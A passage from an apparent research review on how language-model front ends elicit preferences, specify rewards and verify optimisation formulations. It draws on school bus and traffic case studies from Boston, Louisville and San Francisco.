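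Drossman and colleagues argue that people often discover which trade-offs they will accept only after they see a concrete proposal. The experiment can't fully test this because the simulated people's formulas were fixed from the start. The conversations show how a system can find out existing preferences, but not how a person forms new ones. The simulated people also had a tool that showed how good each proposed schedule was for them, whereas a real parent would have to work that out from a timetable.

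A comparison by Ge and colleagues gives some indirect support to the idea that much of the benefit comes from reacting to a proposal. They tested one of Drossman and colleagues' designs on their own incomplete requests, without its solver and tools, so it could ask questions but not show a schedule. It recovered every important fact in 48.9 per cent of runs, barely more than the 47.2 per cent for a language model with no special method. However, the stripped-down version was doing a different task from the one it was designed for.

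Each conversation in the school study involved one person. The best schedule for the transport coordinator may be a bad one for the parent, and the experiment did not require them to agree.

### Conversations that look successful

Earlier evidence seemed more encouraging. In *Can An LLM Elicit Information From Users In Simple Optimization Modelling Dialogues?*, Abdullin, Molla-Aliod and colleagues (2025) used a 2023 version of GPT-4 to simulate conversations about 25 easy word problems from NL4Opt. In one version, the modeller had to discover the problem by questioning a simulated user. In the other, GPT-4 saw the full problem and wrote both sides of the conversation at once.

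Five computer science students rated the 50 conversations, with three students rating each one. Their average success rating was 4.39 out of 5 for the modeller that had to ask about the problem and 4.65 for the one that already knew it. Abdullin and colleagues conclude that a language model can draw out the necessary information.

These ratings only weakly support that conclusion. The students often disagreed about which conversations were good, and some pairs of raters agreed no more than chance would predict. The simulated user also had help that a real one would not have. Whenever the modeller summarised the problem, another component checked the summary against the original description and reported any mistakes to the user. A town official has no complete description to check against.

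In their own review, Abdullin and colleagues found gaps that the high scores could hide. The modeller often failed to confirm what the user needed to decide. In one example, a mug maker said the company sold small, medium and large mugs, but the modeller never established that the question was how many of each to make. In other conversations, it kept asking about topics after several negative answers. In one conversation, a day of strawberry picking was 8,000 minutes long, although a day has only 1,440.

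They did not turn the conversations into formulations or run a solver. Ge and colleagues' later results suggest why this matters, because even when newer models generate sensible questions, an important one is often missing.

### A checklist for the simulator

AgentSUMO, Jeong and colleagues' traffic front end, also asks about gaps, using its list of what a simulation needs.

In one example, an environmental officer asked how more electric vehicles would affect air quality in Gangnam, but did not specify how many vehicles or which pollutants. AgentSUMO suggested electric shares of 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 per cent, and measured carbon dioxide, nitrogen oxides and particulates. In the simulation, particulate emissions fell by 73 per cent when the electric share rose from 0 to 75 per cent.

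The questions made a vague request usable, but they mostly concern what the simulator needs to run. Exhaust emissions fell while electricity use rose, so the result for a wider area could depend on how that electricity is generated. An officer who cared only about Gangnam's streets could ignore this, but the checklist does not ensure that anyone raises it even when the officer is responsible for the whole region.

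The same is true of "reduce congestion". AgentSUMO would prompt the user for the place, the time and the measure to use. Those answers might not settle whether it is acceptable for bus passengers to lose two minutes so that drivers save one. Jeong and colleagues leave testing with planners and policymakers to future work, so it is unknown whether real users would correct the suggested values or just approve them.

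### Turning preferences into numbers

Kuroki, Nakagawa and colleagues (2025), in *LAPPI*, did test their system with people. LAPPI helps someone plan a day in an unfamiliar city:

1. The traveller describes what they like, and GPT-4 suggests places to visit.
2. The traveller chooses some of these places and sets a limit on the total time.
3. GPT-4 gives each place a score from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the traveller's preferences, and estimates how long a visit will take.
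4. Google Maps supplies the travel times, and Gurobi finds the route with the best total score within the time limit, with a small penalty for time.
5. The traveller looks at the route, changes the places or the description, and tries again.

The third step can decide the result. Suppose a traveller prefers culture to shopping and has three hours left, ignoring walking time. A museum takes three hours, while a market and a garden take an hour and a half each. If GPT-4 scores them 8, 5 and 4, the solver skips the museum, because 5 + 4 is more than 8. If it scores the museum 10 instead, the solver chooses the museum. "I prefer culture" is consistent with both scores. A traveller who sees the route can object to the museum's absence without choosing a score.

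Twelve people planned trips with two versions of LAPPI and with ordinary tools, including Google Maps, web search and ChatGPT. They had 20 minutes for each trip. They rated both versions of LAPPI as more efficient and easier than the ordinary tools, but their ratings for enjoyment did not differ significantly. Kuroki and colleagues report that LAPPI's routes kept closer to the time limit and included more places.

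This is a small study, and planning a day out is much easier than planning traffic for a city. Only the traveller has to like the result. A traveller can also spot a disappointing day in an itinerary more easily than a planner can spot an unfair signal plan in a table of averages.

### Whether a fuller description is enough

If the problem is missing information, one remedy would be to ask people for much longer, more precise descriptions. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) tested how well Gemini 3 could write a reward function from such a description.

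They used the pandemic, insulin and merging-traffic simulators from Pan and colleagues' study, with two true rewards for each. One traffic reward was the mean speed of all vehicles, and the other balanced speed against safe distances and smooth driving. In the insulin task, one reward prioritised the patient's health and the other the cost of treatment. Both pandemic rewards weighed critical cases against restrictions, but only one included a political penalty for tightening the rules when infections were low.

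For each reward, language models wrote two descriptions. The realistic one was meant to resemble what a careful person could write, with sections on what to aim for, what to avoid and how to balance competing goals. A model given the code of the true reward wrote the detailed one, which was probably more precise than a real planner could manage.

The researchers then compared how the true reward and Gemini's version ranked 500 simulated runs. Their score is a rank correlation:

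score = share of pairs in the same order − share of pairs in the opposite order

A score of 1 means the two rewards rank every pair of runs the same way, and a score of 0 means they agree no more often than chance.

With the detailed description, Gemini scored 1.00 when the traffic aim was mean speed, but only 0.17 when the aim was to balance speed with safe distances and smooth driving. If there were no ties, a score of 0.17 means the two rewards ordered about 58 per cent of pairs the same way, only slightly more than the 50 per cent expected by chance.

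The perfect score should be treated with some caution, because optimising for mean speed led cars to park on the ramp. The realistic description of that aim allowed a car to "wait a moment on the ramp" to prevent a jam, but the formula for mean speed does not limit how long the car waits. Someone who wrote that description might therefore not want what the formula rewards, even though Gemini reproduced the formula exactly.

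The low score is partly understandable too, because even the detailed description was incomplete. It gave the weights of the reward's three parts, but not the target speed, the shortest safe gap or the acceleration limit. The safe gap in the true reward was one second. A language model could reasonably choose two seconds, a gap that many drivers learn, but its reward would then penalise cars following at 1.5 seconds, which the true reward would not penalise. The description also did not specify whether to add up or average the penalties for unsafe gaps across the controlled cars, which could make a tenfold difference with ten cars.

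Extra detail did not help with the patient's health either. Gemini scored 0.16 with no description of the aim, 0.27 with the realistic description and 0.21 with the detailed one. These differences are smaller than the uncertainty in the results, which came from three repetitions.

### Learning from comparisons

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues propose a method called EARS, which asks for choices between imagined outcomes instead of a complete formula. In its first stage, one language model plays someone with a stake in the result and another plays a facilitator. The models list possible goals, keep those the simulator can measure, and write a small program to calculate each one. They also guess the range of values each quantity could take.

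In the second stage, EARS creates pairs of hypothetical outcomes by picking values from those ranges, and a judge chooses the better outcome in each pair. To make the choice easier, the two outcomes differ in at most two quantities. EARS learns the reward without running the simulator.

An invented pandemic example shows how choices become weights. Let c be the cost of one critical patient and l the cost of one week of lockdown. The judge prefers 20 critical patients and seven weeks of lockdown to 40 patients and two weeks. Avoiding 20 patients is therefore worth more than five weeks:

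20c > 5l, so c > 0.25l

The judge then prefers 40 patients and two weeks to 30 patients and 12 weeks. Avoiding ten patients is not worth ten more weeks:

10c < 10l, so c < l

One critical patient must therefore count for between a quarter of a week and a full week of lockdown. EARS next looks for a pair whose ranking depends on where in this range the true weight lies, such as one that trades ten patients for five weeks. Each answer narrows the range. Another version of the method allows inconsistent answers and finds the weights that best fit them overall.

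In the main test without human judges, another language model read the realistic or detailed description and made the choices. The table compares this approach with asking Gemini to write the reward directly. Higher scores are better.

| True aim | Realistic description: direct | Realistic description: EARS | Detailed description: direct | Detailed description: EARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic, without political cost | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
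| Insulin, health first | 0.27 | 0.85 | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| Insulin, cost first | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Traffic, mean speed | 0.94 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Traffic, speed with safe distances | 0.27 | Lower than direct | 0.17 | 0.20 |

EARS helped most when health came first in the insulin task. The description was the same, so the improvement came from asking the language model to compare outcomes rather than write a formula. EARS also did better on the pandemic task with political cost when it had the detailed description.

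EARS did little for the harder traffic aim. It did worse than direct prompting with the realistic description, and its small advantage with the detailed one was well within the uncertainty. Comparisons can show how a judge weighs different goals, but they may not supply a missing number such as the shortest safe gap. EARS also had almost nothing to improve where a simple formula already captured the aim, as with mean speed.

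A high score for a reward does not guarantee that a policy trained on it will behave well. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compared rankings of existing runs but did not train new policies on the rewards EARS produced. The existing runs came from networks trained on the true reward, so they may include few of the strange strategies, like parking on the ramp, that another reward would encourage.

The "stakeholders" in these experiments were also language models or formulas, not people. When a formula made the choices, the researchers used 1,000 or 2,000 comparisons, and even 1,000 would take a person nearly three hours at ten seconds each. Some of the imagined outcomes might be impossible, such as a severe outbreak with no critical cases. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say it is unclear whether people can judge them meaningfully.

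Real people would also disagree with each other. A bus passenger and a main-road driver comparing the two signal plans at the junction would make opposite choices, and no single set of weights could satisfy both. The version of EARS that assumes perfect consistency would have no solution. The other version would find a compromise that depended on how many of each took part.

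## Optimised school bus plans without a language front end

The bus passenger and the driver at the junction were invented, but Boston had a real dispute of this kind in December 2017, when its school district published an optimised timetable and thousands of people objected. Six years later, a new bus plan in Louisville, Kentucky, failed on its first day. Unlike most of the evidence so far, both cases involved plans for real schoolchildren. Specialists set up the optimisation in both cities without a language front end, so a language model cannot have caused the gap between what people wanted and what they got.

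### What Boston asked for

Boston's 125 public schools started at roughly 7:30, 8:30 or 9:30, so that one bus could serve up to three schools each morning. Families and staff tended to prefer a start between 8:00 and 8:30, but starting every school then would have required far more buses. Most start times dated from 1990. By 2017, 74 per cent of high school pupils started before 8:00, which is bad for teenagers' sleep, and a third of elementary pupils finished after 4:00, when it can be dark in winter.

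In 2016 the district began asking people what they wanted from a new timetable. *From School Buses to Start Times* (Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin, 2019) lists the aims that emerged: more high school pupils starting after 8:00, fewer elementary pupils finishing after 4:00, priority for schools with many special-education pupils, any transport savings going to classrooms, and a fair result.

The three researchers, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), started with the bus routes. District staff had planned these by hand, using 650 buses. The researchers' program needed 530 for the same start times. When the district adopted the optimised routes in autumn 2017, it removed only 50 buses to keep the transition smooth. This saved nearly $5 million a year, and the average ride stayed at about 23 minutes.

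### How the model weighed the aims

Choosing start times is harder, because moving one school affects which other schools its buses can serve. The model gives each possible start time at each school a cost for every aim. It also has costs for pairs of schools, such as two whose times would make it hard to share a bus. The optimiser then looks for the timetable with the lowest weighted total:

total cost = w₁ × (cost for aim 1) + w₂ × (cost for aim 2) + …

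The weights w₁, w₂ and so on express the district's priorities. Bertsimas and colleagues explored tens of thousands of trade-offs between the aims, and the district chose one of the resulting timetables.

The researchers also found a flaw in one of their proxies. Planning every bus route for every possible timetable would have taken too long, so the model scored how well pairs of schools' bus trips fitted together. Optimising that score alone left too few schools with early or late starts, and the district would have needed more buses. They corrected this by adding a term that spreads start times across the morning.

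The district abandoned another measure altogether. It had asked parents and staff to rate possible start times from 1 to 7, and the researchers averaged the ratings into a preference score. But people within the same school disagreed so much that every start time had both supporters and critics. Each extra point in the average could also require dozens more buses.

Dropping the score was reasonable, but the score was the most direct measure of what families wanted for their own school. Bertsimas and colleagues also explored a penalty for moving schools away from their current times, but stability was not one of the district's main aims, and the chosen timetable changed those times a great deal.

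| | Existing timetable | Proposed timetable |
|---|---|---|
| High school pupils starting before 8:00 | 74% | 6% |
| Elementary pupils finishing after 4:00 | 33% | 15% |
| Schools with a new start time | – | 84% |
| Elementary schools moving by two hours or more | – | 17 |

The first two rows show large gains on the stated aims. The last two, from the Boston.com explainer *5 questions about Boston’s plan to change school start times, answered* (2017), help explain the protests.

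### Why the district withdrew the plan

The School Committee, which governs the district, unanimously approved the new policy in early December 2017. When each school's times came out, some families learned that their child's school would start at 7:15 instead of 9:30. GBH (2017), a Boston public broadcaster, reported that high schools were moving later and that officials said elementary schools had to move earlier to keep transport costs down. An earlier finish meant more after-school care, which already cost more than $700 a month for two children at one centre.

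Nearly 9,000 people signed a petition against the changes, and five city councillors asked the district to reconsider. On 22 December, about two weeks after the vote, the district shelved the plan. In a letter to families quoted in Boston Magazine's *Boston Public Schools Won’t Change Start Times in 2018*, Superintendent Tommy Chang maintained that the schedules achieved the district's academic goal but conceded that they disrupted family life more than intended.

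In *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (The Regulatory Review, 2019), the law professor Ellen Goodman reports that the district's consultation reached about 10,000 people. But she says it did not make clear how much individual school days would change, or let families experiment with the model. People could easily support more sleep for teenagers without knowing that a six-year-old would have to get up two hours earlier.

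In their own, more hopeful account, Bertsimas and colleagues describe the plan as delayed to allow time to adjust the weights and constraints, and say the model could include the families' legitimate concerns as further objectives.

"Less disruption" would need a precise meaning. Suppose one timetable moves a single school by two hours, and another moves four schools of the same size by half an hour each. Both total 120 minutes of change. If the penalty is the square of each change in hours, the first scores 4 and the second scores 1. A one-hour limit on changes, which city council president Michelle Wu called for, would rule out the first timetable. The average change, which Drossman and colleagues use in their later school study, would rate the two timetables as equally disruptive.

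A stability objective would also have had a price. Goodman thinks it might have won more support, but at the expense of equity.

### The argument about fairness

Equity was one of the main arguments for the plan. Chang told protesting parents that 10 per cent of white elementary pupils started before 8:00, compared with 31 per cent of Black pupils and 27 per cent of Latino pupils. Under the new timetable, just under half of each group would start that early, according to another report by GBH (2017).

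The plan would have nearly eliminated the difference between the groups, but only by giving more children in every group an early start, including Black and Latino children, who were already more likely to have one. The plan looks better when older pupils are included. The district calculated that about 54 per cent of pupils in each major racial group would start between 8:00 and 9:00, compared with 39 per cent of white pupils under the old timetable.

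The Boston branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, objected for a different reason. It argued that parents of colour were more likely to have low-paid jobs with inflexible hours, so even with equal start times they would find it harder to cope with a school day that ended at 1:15 or 1:55.

The model could in principle take this into account. Its technical appendix gives a formula for comparing two groups of schools:

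equity penalty = (average cost in group 1 − average cost in group 2)²

Suppose half the families in each group have an early start, and the model gives each of those families a cost of 1. Both groups average 0.5, so the penalty is zero. If the correct cost for families in the second group is 3, because their working hours are less flexible, that group's average is 1.5 and the penalty is 1. The formula can therefore represent the NAACP's objection, but only if someone supplies the right costs. The district lacked good data for setting them. Schools with more disadvantaged pupils had lower response rates in its survey, and Bertsimas and colleagues say it was unclear whether richer and poorer families wanted different times for their younger children.

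Ito, an early critic of the plan, later defended it in *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI*. He had co-signed a newspaper article that blamed the city's political process. He then met the researchers, who showed him a photograph of the protesters. Nearly all were white, although white families made up only about 15 per cent of the school population. He concluded that the plan was better for most people, and that the public would have agreed had they understood what it was optimising.

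Ito is right that the loudest opponents did not represent the whole district, but that doesn't answer the NAACP's objection. His prediction about an informed public is also a guess. Some families might have understood the aims and still refused to change their own mornings to meet them.

One complaint may have had more to do with how a promise was translated into the model than with values. Parents at the Henderson School told WBUR (2017) that they could not see why their school would open so much earlier, when the district had promised exceptions for schools with more medically fragile or autistic pupils. An exception sounds like a constraint, but the technical appendix describes something weaker, a preference score for schools with many special-education pupils, weighted by how many each has. That score can improve overall while one of the schools gets a worse time. If this is how the promise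 was modelled, people made the kind of error that researchers now look for in language models.

### Too few drivers in Louisville

Jefferson County Public Schools, which serves Louisville, redesigned its bus routes because it was short of drivers. It hired the routing company AlphaRoute to design a network that could carry more than 60,000 children with just over 600 drivers (Louisville Public Media, 2023). That is about 100 children per driver, more than fit on one bus, so drivers would have to make several trips.

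AlphaRoute's software was meant to reduce the number of routes, which fell from 730 to 600. It also cut the number of stops by nearly half, to 13,000, according to American School & University. Some children would have to walk farther to a stop, but the district expected rides to be more efficient and predictable.

On 9 August 2023, the first day of school, many parents called the police because their children were missing. Some children got home at nearly 10 pm. The district cancelled two days of classes, and officials blamed too steep a learning curve (PBS NewsHour, *Kentucky school district's bus route meltdown draws public outrage, calls for change*, 2023).

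*AI bus route fail* (2023), a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, argues that choosing what to optimise usually matters more than choosing how. It estimates that cutting routes by more than 15 per cent would make the remaining ones more than 15 per cent longer on average, and some much longer. The average increase could be nearly 22 per cent if the same work were spread over 600 routes instead of 730, although having fewer stops would save some of that time.

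The argument fits Louisville less well than it appears to, because the district did not have enough drivers for 730 routes and had to choose what to give up. In March 2024 the school board considered ending bus transport for 14,000 pupils, and one member, James Craig, said the district did not have enough people to transport every student who wanted a ride. If that was already true in 2023, no choice of objective could have produced a plan that served everyone well.

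There is also evidence that the assumptions failed. According to Superintendent Marty Pollio, district officials added stops after the plan was drafted but did not allow for the extra time, as Education Week (2023) reported. When a driver makes several trips, small delays add up. Suppose each of three consecutive trips gains five stops that take two minutes each, and the timetable has no slack:

| Trip | Delay when it starts | Delay from added stops | Delay on arrival |
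|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 minutes | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Second | 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Third | 20 minutes | 10 minutes | 30 minutes |

The original routes could be optimal for the original stops and still fail in this way. In Boston, Bertsimas and colleagues treated travel times as known, but required buses to arrive 10 or 15 minutes before school began, even though unloading might take only three. The extra time made a late trip less likely to delay the next one. In the example above, ten spare minutes per trip would have prevented every delay.

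### How the reviews divided the blame

The Louisville school board hired Prismatic Services, an education consultancy, to investigate. WDRB, a local television station, reported that Prismatic's 248-page audit, released in March 2024, drew on more than 200 interviews. Prismatic faulted both the routing company and the district.

| Part of the project | Problems that Prismatic identified |
|---|---|
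| The plan | "Sub-optimal" work by AlphaRoute, which overlooked nearly all the pupils from two schools |
| The assumptions | "Gut feelings" about how many pupils would ride, and unrealistic goals |
| The execution | Inadequate technology, several major changes at once, missed deadlines, unclear emails, and departments that worked in isolation |

WHAS11, another local station, reported the technology and workload findings, and it described the missed deadlines and unclear emails in a second report.

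AlphaRoute rejected several of these findings. Prismatic said that AlphaRoute delivered its final routes on 17 July, 23 days before school started. Louisville Public Media (2024) reported that AlphaRoute's chief executive, John Hanlon, disputed this timeline and denied that the company had overlooked the two schools. AlphaRoute repeated its objections in a 16-page response to board members and the news outlet.

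Leaving out pupils, like leaving out a constraint, can make a plan look cheaper but never more expensive. If Prismatic is right, this was a silent failure that happened without a language model.

The district's leaders accepted nearly all of Prismatic's recommendations but objected to how the auditor had presented them, as Louisville Public Media's *Pollio, top JCPS staff send board a formal response to transportation audit* (2024) reported. Since both the district and the company had reasons to defend their work, the auditor's account is probably the best available. But it does not show how much better the first day would have gone if the district had carried out the same plan well or started with a better one.

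### Whether the gap needs a language model

These cases answer one question clearly. People can get an optimised plan they do not want without a language model having misunderstood anything.

The cause differed in each city. Boston's timetable achieved what the district asked for on its main measures, and the dispute was largely about whether those gains justified the disruption and who should bear it. Better estimates of travel time would not have settled that. In Louisville, everyone wanted children to reach school and get home on time, but the plan failed because its assumptions were wrong or it was carried out badly. More discussion of priorities could have helped the district decide whom to serve, but it would not have fixed the delays.

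The cities also differed in how far they trusted the optimiser. Boston's program had found a way to cut buses by 18 per cent, but the district cut them by about 8 per cent in the first year. Louisville cut its routes by 18 per cent at once. The comparison is rough, and Louisville may have had too few drivers to move more gradually, but Boston's caution left room for mistakes.

Neither case can show how often optimised plans go wrong, because both became well known for the trouble they caused. They also can't show whether a language front end would have helped. It might have let a Boston parent ask for a different timetable without a researcher's help, but it might also have removed from the process the specialists who noticed that their proxy for transport costs was increasing the number of buses.

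A similar project later went better in San Francisco, again without a language front end. Delarue, Martin and their colleague Zhen Lian produced a few thousand good timetables for the city's 133 schools and put them in a spreadsheet, where officials could tick the conditions they cared about and see the best options. The researchers also simplified the transport calculation, so computing a new timetable took tens of seconds instead of the 30 minutes it took in Boston. The district chose new times by April 2021 and saved nearly $5.5 million a year, according to UVA Darden, the business school where Delarue now teaches. In a survey a year later, a majority of elementary school parents and staff appeared to approve.

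This suggests that people can explore an optimiser's options without telling a language model what they want. The spreadsheet may not explain the outcome, though, because San Francisco also had to comply with a new state law on start times, and its schools were teaching online when the planning began, which made it easier to start afresh.

Drossman and colleagues later added a language front end to the San Francisco problem, but only in their ten-school simulation. They found that general-purpose chatbots sometimes listed possible timetables instead of using a solver, or made silent modelling errors in their own code. Agents with instructions and tools designed for the problem reached better timetables in fewer exchanges, although the advantage shrank with newer language models.

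With a tool like this, a Boston parent could have asked in December 2017 what a one-hour limit on changes would cost and got an answer within minutes, but no researcher would have checked the model behind it.

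## Checking a generated model when no correct model is available

The Boston researchers noticed that their proxy for transport costs was adding buses, and they corrected it. An official who types a request into a language front end has no researcher to catch such an error. She also has no correct model to compare against, because if she had one, she would not need the tool to write it. She therefore can't evaluate the front end in the usual way, by comparing the cost of its solution with a known correct answer.

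Several research groups have tried to catch silent failures without a reference model, but they disagree about what to trust. Some have a second language model judge the formulation. Others argue that this language model may miss whatever the first one missed, so they look for evidence from the solver, which can solve a small problem again with different numbers in milliseconds. All the results below come from test problems, not from plans that anyone used.

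### Asking another language model

In *Opt-Verifier*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini a problem about how much water can flow through a network of reservoirs. Its formulation left out the rule that the water entering an intermediate reservoir must equal the water leaving it. The problem description never stated this rule. When the researchers asked the same language model to name the type of problem and write the standard formulation for it, it included the rule.

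Their system builds on this. Each step uses an agent, meaning a language model with its own instructions:

1. One agent reads the request and lists the type of problem, the variant and the particular conditions.
2. Another writes a formulation from the request and the list.
3. A third agent sees only the formulation and translates it back into a list of the same kind. An evaluator compares the two lists.
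4. After the solver has run, an agent describes the solution in ordinary words, and another looks for anything in it that is impossible or illogical given the request.
5. The comments go to an agent that revises the formulation.

If the school formulation lacks the driver limit, comparing the lists could reveal the omission. A description of the solution could also reveal it, because 20 vans are too many for 10 drivers. But if the first agent overlooks the drivers when it lists the conditions, the limit will be missing from both lists and comparing them won't reveal the omission.

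The table shows the percentage of answers that matched the test set's.

| Test set | Direct request | OptiMUS | Opt-Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| NL4Opt | 64.6 | 83.0 | 96.5 |
| MAMO-Complex | 27.9 | 45.0 | 66.7 |
| ComplexOR | 31.5 | 73.6 | 78.9 |
| IndustryOR | 24.0 | 31.0 | 45.0 |
| OptMATH | 15.6 | 20.2 | 34.3 |

These gains are large, but they come from both the checks and the list, which already improves the first draft. On the two hardest sets, more than half the answers still didn't match after all the checking.

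Lian and colleagues object to this kind of review in principle, arguing that a language model auditing a formulation shares the blind spots that produced the error. Peran and colleagues, citing earlier work, say that language models asked to correct themselves may alternate between right and wrong formulations, or revise one that was already right.

There is some evidence of the second problem. In *ORSMT*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran Opt-Verifier on about 18,000 outputs from six sizes of the language model Qwen2.5. The number of correct answers rose from 4,931 to 7,070, but 511 originally correct answers were lost. In one case, Opt-Verifier rejected a correct minimum cost of 34 in favour of an alternative whose listed costs add up to 37.

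The evidence for shared blind spots is weaker. Li and Hai (2026), in *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, gave language models 60 correct formulations and 132 altered ones, and asked for a verdict on each. (24 of the alterations were practically harmless.)

| Judge | Altered formulations flagged | Correct formulations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87.1% | 53.3% |
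| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 43.2% | 1.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, one verdict | 91.7% | 20.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, majority of five | 93.2% | 11.7% |

A strong judge did well in this test, but the researchers had inserted the errors mechanically. The test therefore doesn't measure what worries Lian and colleagues, which is a language model checking for mistakes it would make itself. A larger test doesn't measure this either, because DeepSeek V4 Flash judged 5,769 formulations written by a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. DeepSeek caught 96.5 per cent of the formulations with wrong answers, but it also rejected 35.6 per cent of those with right answers.

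### Changing a number and solving again

ReLoop, the system Lian and colleagues built, leaves the verdict to the solver. If a condition is really in the formulation, a drastic change to its number should change the result. ReLoop works as follows:

1. A language model reads the request and lists the conditions and cost terms that should be in the formulation, with the number that governs each.
2. The software changes one number drastically. It multiplies a capacity or a cost by 0.001, a demand or a revenue by 100, and most other numbers by 0.01.
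3. The solver runs again, and the software calculates how far the best cost has moved:

change = |new cost − old cost| ÷ |old cost|

4. If the change is below 5 per cent, the software warns that the condition is probably missing and asks a language model to repair the program. Between 5 and 30 per cent, it records the result but does nothing. A larger change counts as a pass, and so does a problem that no longer has a solution.

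In the school example, the software cuts the number of drivers from 10 to 0.01. The correct formulation then has no solution, so it passes. The formulation without the driver limit still returns 20 vans at 1,800, so the software finds no change and issues a warning.

The language model still has to read the request and list the drivers, but it does not have to judge whether the formulation includes them. Lian and colleagues report that the exact thresholds matter little, as accuracy varied by less than 1 per cent when they moved the lower threshold between 1 and 10 per cent.

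The repair step that follows the warning is more doubtful. Because a repair can do harm, ReLoop returns to the earlier version if the repaired program crashes or its cost changes by more than 4 per cent. This protects correct formulations from bad repairs, but as described it would also undo many good repairs. Adding the driver limit raises the cost of the school plan by 8.3 per cent, from 1,800 to 1,950, so ReLoop would restore the faulty version, though the warning would remain in the output.

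### Why a correct formulation can fail the threshold test

Suppose the town can also hire up to 6 taxis, each with 4 seats, for 100 a day. A taxi costs more than a van and carries fewer children, so the best plan uses none and still costs 1,950. If the software cuts the limit from 6 taxis to 0.006, the best plan and its cost stay the same, so ReLoop would report the taxi limit as missing even though the model includes it.

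The same thing can happen with any limit that the best plan does not reach. In an example from Li and Hai, a bakery chain chooses which of three depots to operate. The cheapest plan closes one of them, so its capacity has no effect on the cost. Their version of the threshold test gave the correct formulation four warnings, the first about the closed depot's capacity.

To see how common this is, Li and Hai ran the threshold test on 326 correct formulations from NL4Opt, and it flagged 54.9 per cent of them. They used their own reimplementation of only the detection step, so the result does not show how often ReLoop as a whole would spoil a correct program. But they also prove that no other threshold would solve the problem. At any threshold above zero, the test flags some correct formulations because they have so much spare capacity, and at zero it never flags anything.

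### Tests that a correct formulation always passes

Li and Hai's alternative uses more of optimisation theory's predictions. Each number in a request has a role, such as a limit, a requirement or a cost, and that role determines how the best result can change when the number does. The table shows five of their tests applied to errors in the school formulation.

| Change | Correct formulation | Faulty formulation |
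|---|---|---|
| Raise the driver limit from 10 to 25 | The cost cannot rise | Inequality reversed: the cost rises from 1,800 to 2,250 |
| Set the number of drivers to 0 | No plan exists | Driver limit missing: 20 vans, 1,800 |
| Make vans extremely expensive | Same cost as banning vans, 2,000 | Van cost missing: 1,500, but 2,000 if vans are banned |
| Set the number of pupils to 0 | The cost is 0 | 240 fixed in the code: 1,950 |
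| Exchange all the numbers for buses and vans | The cost stays at 1,950 | Van price multiplied by five: the cost goes from 2,000 to 7,950 |

The test in the first row works because raising a limit, like leaving it out, only adds plans to choose from. The exchange in the last row is harmless because it only swaps labels. If "buses" now have 12 seats and cost 90 while "vans" have 60 seats and cost 500, the town has the same choices as before.

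Another test looks for diminishing returns. If the solver may use fractions of a vehicle, an extra driver can never save more than the previous one did. For a limit of D drivers:

cost at D ≤ half of (cost at D − 1 plus cost at D + 1)

In the school example, each driver from the fifth to the twentieth saves 12.50 a day, and further drivers save nothing.

These tests need no threshold for "barely moved", only small allowances for rounding and a limit on how extreme the prices can be. A violation proves that the formulation does not treat a number as its stated role requires, and identifies that number. A full set of tests takes about 25 solver runs and 0.014 seconds for a typical small problem.

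This reasoning applies to optimisation but not to a traffic simulator. An optimiser can ignore an option that doesn't help, but drivers who each choose their own fastest route may use a new road even when doing so lengthens everyone's trip. This happened with the link road in Braess's example, so a rule that extra capacity can never make things worse would wrongly fail a simulation that was working properly.

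### What the tests catch without a correct formulation

Li and Hai planted 6,947 single errors in the 326 formulations. The tests flagged none of the correct formulations and caught 56.1 per cent of the errors of five core kinds. Li and Hai stress both results, but the software had to consult a correct formulation to catch that share of the errors, and an official does not have one.

The software needs a correct formulation for tests such as setting the number of drivers to zero. It solves the correct formulation with that change to establish that there should be no plan. In real use, it has only the generated formulation, in which 20 vans would run without drivers. Comparing that formulation with itself proves nothing, so the software skips this test. The table shows how much working without a correct formulation changes the results. The first five errors listed are the core kinds.

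| Planted error | Caught with a correct formulation to consult | Caught without one | Flagged by the threshold test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed inequality | 73.3% | 49.6% | 63.6% |
| Omitted constraint | 42.9% | 0.0% | 86.8% |
| Two limits or requirements swapped | 41.4% | 16.5% | 62.9% |
| Missing term in the objective | 44.2% | 19.9% | 89.8% |
| Maximising instead of minimising, or the reverse | 100.0% | 100.0% | 56.4% |
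| Limit or requirement fixed in the code | 60.8% | 37.5% | 91.3% |
| One number multiplied by ten | 38.8% | 38.5% | 78.4% |
| No error | 0.0% | 0.0% | 54.9% |

Without a correct formulation, detection of the core errors falls to about 29 per cent. Detection of omitted constraints, which Peran and colleagues count among the most common errors, falls from 42.9 per cent to zero.

The threshold test catches most omissions, but it also flags more than half of correct formulations. Which test is more useful depends on how many drafts are faulty. Suppose 20 of 100 drafts lack a constraint and the rest are correct. The threshold test would flag about 17 of the faulty drafts and 44 of the correct ones, so 28 per cent of its warnings would be right. If 80 of the 100 drafts were faulty, about 86 per cent of its warnings would be right. On hard problems like those in RetailOpt-190, where most drafts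 are wrong, false alarms are a much smaller problem than Li and Hai suggest.

The choice of test also depends on the cost of a mistake. For formulations written by Qwen2.5-7B, Li and Hai calculate that the threshold test becomes cheaper once an undetected error costs at least 1.75 times as much as reviewing a flag. They present this as a point in favour of their own tests, which also make repairs easier by showing where the fault lies. But a bus plan that uses ten more drivers than necessary would cost a town far more than two reviews, so the threshold test would be cheaper in that case.

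An official could run the missing test herself by asking the tool to plan for a day with no drivers, when she knows there should be no buses. If it returned 20 vans at 1,800, she would know the limit was missing. She would learn nothing from the same question about the taxis, because the right plan doesn't use them.

The tests have one clear advantage over comparing a model's best value with the correct one, because they can catch errors that leave this value unchanged. Of 5,545 planted errors that the tests could in principle detect, 1,321 were of this kind. The tests caught 40.4 per cent of these when a correct formulation was available.

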